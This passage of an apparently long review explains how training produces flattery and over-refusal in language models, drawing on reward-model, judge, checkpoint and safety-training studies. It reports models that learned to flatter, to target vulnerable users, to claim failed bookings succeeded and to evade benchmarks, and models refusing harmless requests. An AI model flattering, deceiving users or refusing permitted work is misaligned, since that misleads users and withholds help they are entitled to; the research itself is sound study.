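Sharma and colleagues provide better evidence that the reward model failed to screen out flattery. When they placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation that the reward model scored, the answers it selected from the same candidates were consistently less flattering. They also drew 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to flatter. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model picked a flattering answer about 75 per cent of the time, while a perfect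 selector would have done so only about 25 per cent of the time. In about half the cases, then, the reward model picked a flattering answer even though a truthful one was available.

### When a language model is the judge

Many developers use a language model in place of human raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues showed their flattering and plain versions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the flattering version 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about 50 per cent of the time. With only 100 pairs, the figures are uncertain by several points, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

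If such a judge supplied the comparisons for a reward model, an 80–20 preference for flattery would give a reward gap of 1.4 points. With β at 1, a starting flattery rate of 20 per cent would rise to 50 per cent, assuming the gap is the same for every pair. If people supplied the comparisons and split evenly, the rate would stay at 20 per cent. A developer could therefore make a model much more flattering without rewarding it for pleasing users.

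Actual training with a judge has produced a much smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using a language model to score answers against written criteria. Claude Opus wrote each set of criteria to promote a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. It wasn't told anything about flattery, but some of the criteria encouraged it anyway. Those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on criteria that promoted the opposite of each value.

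After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately with 39.9 per cent of test prompts, compared with 36.9 per cent for the models trained on the opposites. The models trained to promote the value had the higher rate for all 20 values. Training with a neutral judge gave a rate of 37.9 per cent, so promoting the values added only 2 points. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500, and was still growing when training ended.

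The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to make a judge favour flattery. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can reward flattery, but not that they usually do. An auditor would also struggle to detect an effect this small, because with 300 prompts per model, the standard error on a difference between two such rates is about 4 points.

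### Flattery from a warm tone

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) increased flattery with SFT alone. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to sound like a close, supportive friend while keeping the facts unchanged. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

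The warm models made about 7 percentage points more errors than the originals on factual and medical questions. When the user also stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points, so only about 4 of those points depended on the false belief. The rest came from ordinary mistakes, which a test could easily count as flattery. The difference was similar, at 11.9 points, when users said they were sad, even though these users had suggested no answer.

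To check that the warmth was responsible, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher, so the conversations and the training procedure can't explain the warm models' extra errors. Instructing the original models to be warm through a system prompt also increased errors, by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, but less consistently than training did.

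This fine-tuning didn't reward agreement, but all five models had already been through their developers' post-training, which may have linked warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could strengthen such a link, whether it came from preference training or from human writing, where people often soften the truth to be kind. The experiment therefore shows that flattery can increase without a new reward for it, though earlier rewards may still have contributed.

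Answer length and refusal rate make it harder to tell how these models were trained. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The models learned flattery from example answers, but an auditor who saw more flattery without longer answers might infer a reward for user approval rather than a general preference reward. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to add little text when it rewrote the example answers, so the models' shorter answers may be a result of the dataset's construction rather than of warmth itself.

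Flattery can also rise without any change to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question. The increase in inappropriate agreement averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A chatbot that remembers its users may therefore flatter them more than the same model does in a test with no history.

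### Training on thumbs-up clicks

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on user approval, the reward that people most often blame for flattery. Other language models played the users. The training method, KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each answer, which a thumbs-up button provides. After each round, the updated model talked to more simulated users and received new feedback.

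Within a few rounds, the model became extremely flattering. It agreed with users' political views, even extreme ones, and encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family changed in the same way. The users were simulated, and their instructions led them to reward such answers, so the experiment shows what training on approval can do but provides little evidence of how real users give feedback.

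The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in therapy conversations reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from background descriptions in its prompt and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A model trained on paid raters' comparisons usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average.

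Standard tests can miss this behaviour completely. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on two of the flattery tests by Sharma and colleagues, and in the 2 per cent case the difference disappeared. Even when general safety comparisons, added to counteract the harmful behaviour, made up 75 per cent of the training data, the behaviour fell only slightly. The benchmark scores improved, however, so an auditor relying on them would have thought the problem was solved.

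Williams and colleagues also had a judge model remove harmful conversations before training. In a ticket-booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A developer can therefore have a safeguard in place and still get a model that puts approval first, if the safeguard misses the particular behaviour.

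### Narrowing down the cause

A model may flatter because training rewarded it for winning approval from users, raters or a judge model. It may also have imitated warm example answers, or be following an instruction to play a friendly persona. Or the reward for correctness may have been too weak to offset an ordinary preference for agreement, as in OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update.

The easiest test is to remove the system prompt, the user profile and the conversation history, where the developer's API allows it. If most of the flattery disappears, the auditor has found its immediate cause and has little reason to suspect that a training reward produced it. If the flattery remains, the auditor can ask the same factual questions with no stated belief, with a correct one and with a false one. Giving approval more weight in the reward should mainly matter when the user states a view. Giving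 correctness less weight should also increase errors when the user states none. These predictions come from the theory, and none of these experiments tested them by varying either weight separately.

Warmth training also increased errors when users stated no belief, so the auditor needs to distinguish its effects from those of a weak reward for correctness. A reassuring tone and a sharp rise in errors when the user is sad would point towards warmth training. They wouldn't show whether the model learned warmth from examples or from a reward, because a reward based on user or rater preferences may also favour warm answers.

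An auditor can look for signs of training on user feedback by presenting the same bad plan twice, once as a user who seems independent and once as a user who seems to rely heavily on the chatbot. A model that gave the independent user sound advice and the reliant user extreme encouragement would resemble the models that Williams and colleagues trained. A modest difference is much weaker evidence, because warm models responded to users' sadness and all 14 models responded to a user profile, even though the experiments didn't train any of them on user feedback.

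To tell whether a model learned flattery from imitation or from reward, someone has to measure its flattery before reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2 from the start of its reinforcement learning, so they could see that flattery was already present. A developer can also score matched flattering and plain answers with each reward term, or retrain with the warm examples rewritten in a neutral style, but an outside auditor can't run any of these tests.

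## Training experiments on refusal

People also often attribute over-refusal to the developer giving safety too much weight, and experiments give this explanation some support. But researchers have made models refuse harmless requests in other ways, by using unbalanced safety data, by removing a reward for helpfulness and, in one case, by letting a reward for harmful reasoning dominate training.

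### A safety weight that adjusts itself

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an early method that several later ones build on, lets the training algorithm choose how much weight to give safety. Crowdworkers judged separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful. For the prompt "How to become a serial killer", a rater can call the detailed answer more helpful and the refusal safer. Raters agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

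The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness choices and a cost model $C$ on the harm choices. Harmful answers have a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. The chat model then has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The developer chooses $d$, which sets how strict the limit is. The algorithm turns the limit into a penalty and maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] + d)$, where the multiplier λ acts as the weight on safety. λ rises while answers are too harmful on average and falls once they are safe enough. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, gives the update as

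$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is how far the recent average cost exceeds the limit and α is a step size. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, an excess of 2 raises λ to 1.22, and a cost 2 points under the limit lowers it to 0.82 (invented figures).

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model based on Meta's LLaMA. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to their test prompts had fallen from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human raters also found the model more helpful. Each round added new comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier.

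Safe RLHF provides a better test by comparing its adjustable multiplier with fixed weights. It trained models on $R - \nu C$, with the safety weight ν fixed at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. This supports the popular explanation only indirectly, because GPT-4 judged which answers were more helpful and nobody counted refusals of harmless requests. A model with a safety weight of 100 might be less helpful because it refuses too often or because it gives vague answers.

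Like the weights of Moskovitz and colleagues, λ adjusts itself, so there is no single safety weight for an auditor to recover. λ also depends on the starting model, because a model that was already fairly safe needs a smaller λ to meet the same limit. Two developers could therefore choose the same limit, end up with different weights and release models that behave alike.

Refusal rates can also change after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that sets the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes, without changing its parameters. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) added a fixed "refusal vector" to the internal activations of an already trained Qwen2.5-7B. This cut harmful compliance from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but it also cut full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent.

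### A safety reward that penalises refusals

In 2024, OpenAI researchers tried to replace most human safety labels with written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, sorted requests by the response they wanted: a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal (for example, to someone asking about methods of self-harm), or ordinary help. A language model acting as grader estimated the probability that an answer had each of about 20 properties, such as containing an apology, declining the request or judging the user. The total reward was

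$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for property $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. A fitting procedure chose the weights so that, as far as possible, better answers to a request beat worse ones by at least 1 point. On harmless requests, the rules rank helping above refusing. This safety term therefore rewards the model for complying when it should, and a heavier weight on it could reduce over-refusal.

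Mu and colleagues compared this model with one trained only for helpfulness and with one trained on human safety data as well. These are the results of their automated tests:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 13.0% | 2.2% | 3.1 |
| With human safety data | 1.0% | 15.6% | 3.4 |
| With rule-based rewards | 6.1% | 5.1% | 3.2 |

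The automated tests used the same grader as training, but human evaluators found a similar pattern. In their evaluation, the human-data model refused 15.3 per cent of harmless requests and the rule-based model refused 3.0 per cent. On XSTest, the human-data model refused only 4.5 per cent.

Mu and colleagues emphasise that the rules gave the best balance between safety and usefulness. The last column suggests a more modest conclusion, that the human-data model is stricter than the others but no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That column applies the earlier signal-detection measure and counts every safe answer as a refusal, which is rough because the safety figures seem to include answers to harmless requests too.

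The researchers also added the rules to two reward models that made chat models over-refuse, one trained on the human safety data and one on outdated safety data. Over-refusals fell by 16 and 10 per cent respectively. An auditor comparing the models before and after might well have guessed that the developer had relaxed its safety training, even though it had added a second safety reward.

### Refusals that come from the data

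Mu and colleagues had to repair the human data before training the human-data model in the table. In the first training run, the model refused every harmless request in the test set, which also gave it a perfect safety score. They found that the comparisons for harmless requests contained too few refusals with low ratings, so the reward model hadn't learned that refusing those requests was bad. Human safety data made up only about 1 per cent of the reward model's comparisons, so a small amount of unbalanced data was enough to cause these refusals.

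The mix of prompts can have a similar effect. When Mu and colleagues increased the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in reinforcement learning, the model became safer but refused more harmless requests. The reward formula hadn't changed, but an auditor would see the same trade-off that a heavier safety weight produces.

The largest grader identified the properties of answers correctly 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest only 44 per cent. Chat models trained with smaller graders over-refused more but were about equally safe, whereas a heavier safety weight should make a model somewhat safer as well as more likely to refuse. The smaller graders presumably failed to identify requests that deserved help, so they rewarded refusing in general.

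SFT can also cause over-refusal, without any reward. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) added example answers to unsafe requests to an ordinary SFT dataset. A few hundred examples made the models much safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 2 paper, from the same year, reports that false refusals became more common as the researchers added safety data to fine-tuning. They remained rare on ordinary requests but were much more common on harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

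A generally cautious model would refuse borderline requests of many kinds, whereas one that has learned to react to certain words refuses requests that are clearly harmless. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives examples from Llama-3-8B. The model declined to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, it said it couldn't provide a response that might seem discriminatory. On one benchmark, the newer Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, about twice its overall rate of 8.6 per cent. Al Hasan and Biswas tested finished models, so they couldn't trace these refusals to particular training data. But a higher weight on a sound safety score wouldn't explain why a model treated a statement of pride in one's heritage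 as dangerous.

### Taking away the reward for helpfulness

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, a model that can look things up before it answers, with and without a reward term that discourages refusal. Correct answers to factual questions earned a reward. On harmful instructions, a judge model gave unsafe answers −1.5 points and scored safe ones by helpfulness, from 1 for a flat refusal to 4 for a full answer. Safe search queries earned a small additional reward. In the second version, every safe answer earned the same score, however helpful it was.

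| Qwen-2.5-7B search agent | Refusals on OR-Bench | Unsafe answers on OR-Bench | Unsafe answers on three sets of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.4% | 10.7% | 29.1%, 27.3%, 83.9% |
| Trained with the helpfulness score | 12.1% | 6.6% | 2.2%, 0.2%, 1.9% |
| Trained without it | 27.3% | 5.3% | 2.6%, 1.6%, 1.9% |

Without the helpfulness score, the model refused more than twice as many of the 300 OR-Bench prompts but was hardly any safer. The difference in refusals is nearly five times its standard error.

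The second version removed the counterweight to the safety term, but it also raised the reward for refusing. Every safe answer now earned 4 points, so a flat refusal went from 1 point to 4, while the penalty for unsafe answers stayed the same. The gap between refusing and giving an unsafe answer therefore grew from 2.5 points to 5.5. A heavier safety weight would also widen that gap.

To see how this affects the choice, suppose the model could answer a request in full, and the judge would call that answer safe with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

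$$4p - 1.5\,(1 - p)$$

With the helpfulness score, this beats the 1 point for a refusal whenever $p$ is above about 45 per cent. Without the score, a refusal earns 4 points and a full answer can never earn more, so the model has no reason to take even a 1 per cent risk. Zhan and colleagues didn't train a version in which every safe answer earned 1 point, which would have removed the counterweight without widening the gap.

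Mu and colleagues ran a similar test and found a much smaller effect. When they dropped the helpfulness reward model on safety-related prompts and kept only the rules, over-refusals rose slightly. This is probably because their rules already rewarded helping with harmless requests, so the model kept much of its incentive not to over-refuse. Whether removing a "helpfulness" term causes over-refusal therefore depends on what the safety term rewards.

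### Safe completions

Zhan and colleagues based their scoring on safe completions, a method that OpenAI published in 2025 and used for GPT-5. Older safety training often taught a model to decide whether to answer or refuse a request. The safe-completions method scores the answer itself, which must be safe, and gives higher scores to safe answers that are more useful. A partial answer or a harmless alternative therefore scores higher than a flat refusal.

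One OR-Bench prompt asks which harmless compounds to order online for a YouTube video that imitates a dangerous chemical reaction. Under Zhan and colleagues' scoring, a flat refusal earns 1 point and safe alternatives earn 3. If the judge would call a full answer safe 60 per cent of the time, that answer's expected reward is 1.8 points, so offering alternatives is the best choice. If the developer doubles the penalty for unsafe answers to −3, the full answer's expected reward drops to 1.2, but a flat refusal still earns 1 point and offering alternatives is still the best choice.

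A developer who switches to safe completions could therefore reduce refusals while strengthening the safety reward. An auditor who counted only refusals would probably conclude that the developer had weakened it.

The refusal count can also be too high. In response to the YouTube question, SafeSearch refused to explain how to imitate dangerous reactions, then offered safe alternatives that would still look impressive. The OR-Bench grader classified this as a refusal, although Zhan and colleagues reasonably argue that it was helpful. Grading the amount of useful information, as Zheng and colleagues did with their checklists, would avoid both errors.

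### Opposite rewards within one answer

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, tried to reduce refusals by rewarding harmful reasoning. They argue that a model that avoids every risky thought can't work out whether an alarming request is innocent. They trained a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters) to explore the harmful reading of a request before writing a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the model earned up to 0.3 points for harmful reasoning and up to 1 point for a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it earned points for being helpful and not refusing.

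Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole text. The safety of the final answers soon stopped improving because it was already close to its maximum, so the reward for harmful reasoning came to dominate training even though neither reward's weight had changed. The reasoning became more harmful, even on harmless prompts. Answers to those prompts became less helpful, and Kim and Kumar report that this made over-refusal worse.

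They next tried to restore the balance by ignoring attempts whose final answer already had the maximum safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together in the starting model. They succeeded when they gave the reasoning tokens only the reward for reasoning and the answer tokens only the reward for a safe answer.

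The final model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance. A model trained with the summed rewards scored 0.910, and one rewarded only for the safety of its final answer scored 0.892. All three had the same training data, which included some harmless OR-Bench prompts, and the same judge to discourage refusals, so those don't explain the differences. The combined measure is the quadratic mean of the share of attacks resisted and the share of harmless requests answered. A model with 93 per cent on both gets about the same score as one with 100 and 85 per cent, so part of the improvement may have come from greater safety rather than fewer refusals.

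### Weight, data or a missing counterweight

An auditor who finds too many refusals should first check, where possible, that a separate filter didn't issue them. The auditor can then compare how the model handles harmless and harmful requests, reword the requests, and look at what the refusals contain. The experiments suggest these patterns, relative to an otherwise similar model:

| Possible cause | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Other signs |
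|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier weight on a sound safety score | More | Fewer | Refusals mostly on borderline requests, across many topics |
| Safety data or a grader that reacts to alarming words | More | About the same | The decision changes when the wording does |
| Too few low-rated refusals in the comparisons | More | Fewer | Refusals even of plainly harmless requests |
| No reward for helpfulness | More | About the same | Flat refusals, with few partial answers or alternatives |

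The signs in the last row come from SafeSearch. When Zhan and colleagues removed the helpfulness score, the average helpfulness of safe answers on StrongREJECT, one of the sets of harmful prompts, fell from 2.65 to 1.70. The rate of unsafe answers didn't change, but this is weaker evidence. The rate was already close to zero, so a heavier safety weight could also have left it unchanged. Without harmful prompts that the model still sometimes answers unsafely, an auditor will find it hard to tell a missing helpfulness score from a heavier safety weight.

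Both error rates varied widely among the 21 openly available models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested. Four of them show the range:

| Model, on OR-Bench | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek may differ because their developers weighted safety differently, since each model does better on one measure and worse on the other. A difference in weighting can't fully explain why Airavata did worse than Llama on both measures, or why Qwen did better on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. It should have been clearly negative if the models had differed mainly in how heavily their developers weighted safety. But they also differ in their base models and general ability, so the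 low correlation doesn't show that safety data were responsible.

The pattern that suggests a heavy safety weight is the least conclusive, because unbalanced comparisons can also make a model both safer and more likely to refuse. In an extreme case, refusals of plainly harmless requests would suggest that the data was the cause. In a milder case, such as the human-data model that refused 15.6 per cent of harmless requests, an auditor would have little evidence for either cause. Mu and colleagues had more evidence because they could inspect the comparisons and see which examples were missing.

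## Checkpoint studies: at which training stage the behaviours appear

Some developers publish a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each training stage. Researchers can run the same test on every copy to see when a behaviour appears, which they can't do with most commercial models. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, are the most useful models for this because their developers also released most of the training data. Studies of these and similar models have concentrated on flattery, much of which seems to appear before preference training begins.

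### Flattery after each stage

Yang and colleagues ran their three flattery tests on all three models. The table gives the percentage of answers that count as flattering.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-wrong changes (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
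| Agreement with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Social flattery (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT model's flattery score was at least 92 per cent of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of flattery.

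The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50 per cent on the opinion test. Even the pretrained Tülu 3 had 78 per cent of the preference-trained model's score. If we count only the part of each score above 50 per cent, Tülu 3 after SFT had 83 per cent of the preference-trained model's.

The count of four in nine also depends on which measures are averaged. The social flattery score combines four of the seven measures that Yang and colleagues report. One of the other three is how often the model gave only indirect guidance to Reddit posters who had behaved badly. During preference training, this rose by 18.1 points in OLMo 3 and 15.7 in Tülu 3. If all seven measures are included, Tülu 3's small fall in social flattery becomes a rise of about 1.5 points, which would make the count five in nine.

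OLMo 3's agreement with opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after preference training. On political questions, agreement rose from 75.2 to 93.0 per cent. The test discards evasive answers, but the number of answers with a clear position hardly varied between checkpoints, so evasion doesn't explain the rise. Yang and colleagues don't identify the cause, and they couldn't examine the answers from this stage because the developers released only its prompts and rewards. An auditor would probably have attributed the rise to a reward for user approval. Tülu 3 also went through such a stage, but its agreement rose by only 1.5 points, so verifiable rewards don't always have this effect.

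Yang and colleagues also compared how much data each training stage used. Counting repeated passes, SFT used about 43 times as many examples as preference training in SmolLM3, 17 times in OLMo 3 and 7 times in Tülu 3. To estimate how flattering the data were, they found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers on the opinion test, then measured how far each training example pointed in that direction. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from SFT.

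This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores. One of OLMo 3's highest-scoring datasets consists of school mathematics problems about people, which are not flattering. The number of examples is also a poor guide to the effect of preference training, which learns from the difference between two answers. But in all three models' data, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so preference training did favour higher-scoring answers.

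### Do pretrained models flatter?

Since researchers began measuring flattery, they have disagreed about whether it first appears in pretraining or later. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. They also found more flattery in larger models. Wei and colleagues (2023) found flattery in pretrained versions of Google's PaLM with at least 62 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But when the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's models, the pretrained ones showed little or no flattery. Only later models that had been instruction-tuned clearly agreed with the user.

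Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount this history and argue that researchers were measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lines, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they calculated how strongly the model preferred its own answer $a$ to a wrong answer $b$, and how much of that lead it lost when a user or someone else claimed that $b$ was right:

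$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(b), \qquad \text{push} = \text{lead without the claim} - \text{lead with the claim}$$

The model switches to $b$ only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the original lead. In an invented example, a pretrained model has a lead of 1 and the push is 2, so it switches. After further training, the lead is 5 and the push is 3, so it keeps its answer even though the claim now influences it more. In the models tested, post-training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20. A test that counts only changed answers can therefore show less flattery after post-training even if the model gives the user's claim just as much weight as before.

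Every pretrained model shifted its answers towards a claim in the prompt, and the shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Much of this shift may not be deference, though, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't say that B is correct, had at least half the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

The result was different when the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three pretrained models that could still answer in the required format mostly kept their answers. Every later checkpoint, including those that had been through only SFT, abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained version. In Tülu 3, the SFT model did so most often and preference training reduced the behaviour, but in OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, the behaviour increased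 at every stage.

This distinction also helps explain why Yang and colleagues' pretrained models changed so many right answers to wrong ones. In their version of SycEval, every rebuttal names a wrong answer, and half the rebuttals come before the question. Even pretrained models defer to rebuttals placed there, so the score mixes the two behaviours.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) casts doubt on whether an auditor can always attribute giving way to a bare objection to post-training. The study followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lines. In each conversation, the user described something they had done, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asked whether it was wrong. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user object or state the opposite opinion. To isolate the effect of pressure,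 they subtracted the rate at which the model changed its verdict after a neutral remark.

Most model lines already yielded to opposing opinions before post-training. In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points early in mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses selected data. The developers had introduced instruction-style examples at that point. In Apertus, another open model, the effect rose from 10 points before SFT to 27 after it. Post-training as a whole typically raised or lowered the effect by about 11 points.

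The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because a pretrained model would be expected to stick less firmly to a verdict that a researcher wrote for it than to an answer it would generate itself. OLMo 3 also shows that "pretrained" no longer means a model has seen only ordinary text, so developers can introduce a conversational habit before any stage they call SFT.

Huang and Cai also looked at which questions led a model to change its verdict under pressure, and post-training mattered much more for this. They tried to predict the pattern in finished models from other checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that changed without pressure. For opposing opinions, using a model's own preference-trained checkpoint removed 85 to 98 per cent of the remaining prediction error. Using the best of the models trained in a different way from the same pretrained model removed at most 44 per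 cent, and using the pretrained model itself removed at most 15 per cent. Post-training can therefore change which questions a model flatters on while leaving its average rate of flattery almost unchanged, so an auditor comparing two versions should compare their answers question by question.

### Level and change

A model can get most of its flattery from SFT and still become more flattering during preference training. Yang and colleagues' main argument is about how flattering the model already is after SFT. Shapira and colleagues define amplification as a change from the starting model, which here is the SFT model.

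Measuring in percentage points also makes later stages look less important, because the same shift in log-odds changes a rate less when the rate is already high. In Tülu 3's opinion scores, SFT added 12.7 points and preference training added 7.2, but in log-odds the increases were 0.77 and 0.72. Converting to log-odds doesn't support the usual explanation for SmolLM3, because its score didn't change during preference training.

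A mixture of rises and falls is also consistent with the covariance theorem, but the checkpoint results are evidence against the broader claim that flattery generally comes from preference training.

Even the size of a change depends heavily on the test. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints on 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers in 11 ways without naming an alternative. OLMo 3 gave way 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after preference training, and the rate stayed about the same in the final stage. On Yang and colleagues' version of SycEval, preference training raised the rate only from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent, with a rise of 6.6 points on mathematics questions and a fall of 4.5 on medical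 ones.

### Flattery inherited from another model

Blank and colleagues then looked for the cause. In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and its much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. This let the developers assume that the preferred answer was usually better without asking anyone to compare the two. But Qwen3-32B also gave way to pushback 22.5 times as often as the smaller model.

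When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on these pairs alone, it gave way 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. They also trained Tülu 3's SFT model on pairs made the same way, which more than doubled its rate. Tülu 3's official preference data, which drew on a wider pool of models, had slightly reduced it.

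The OLMo 3 pairs contained almost no flattery to copy, so a developer who inspected them for it would have found nothing wrong. A judge model classified 5.9 per cent of the preferred answers as agreeing with a position the user had expressed, compared with 6.4 per cent of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was the preferred one 10.6 per cent of the time.

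The likely explanation is that preference training teaches the model to resemble one author rather than the other. If model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

This reward is high for any answer that $C$ is more likely to give than $R$, whatever its content. Training on ordinary questions can therefore also move a model towards $C$ in other ways, including how it responds to pushback. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of authors, the log ratio of the two authors' rates of giving way explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Larger models often gave way more, so differences in general ability could account for part of this correlation.

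OLMo 3's preference training directly caused the flattery, but the comparisons used in that training didn't favour flattering answers. If a reward for flattery was involved at all, Alibaba may have used it when training Qwen3-32B. Blank and colleagues didn't trace how that model learned to flatter.

SFT data can pass on habits too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models generated a sizeable part of the SFT data for the models they studied. Those frontier models had already been through preference training, and their detailed training recipes are secret. Flattery that appears at SFT may therefore come from a reward that another company used. As a preliminary check, they scored human-written Reddit replies along the same internal direction. The replies scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data, but this could be because people write in a different style from chatbots.

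In OLMo 3, fine-tuning the SFT model on the preferred answers alone increased flattery less than half as much as preference training, which compares preferred answers with rejected ones. Still, an auditor may correctly conclude that a reward made a model flattering but be wrong about whose reward it was.

### Length and refusals

These four studies measured flattery, so they don't show when excess length or over-refusal appears. The SFT data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 include safety datasets such as WildJailbreak, so either model could have learned to refuse too much before training used any reward. Excess length could come from the models that wrote the SFT examples, or it could grow during preference training, as it did in Park and colleagues' DPO experiments.

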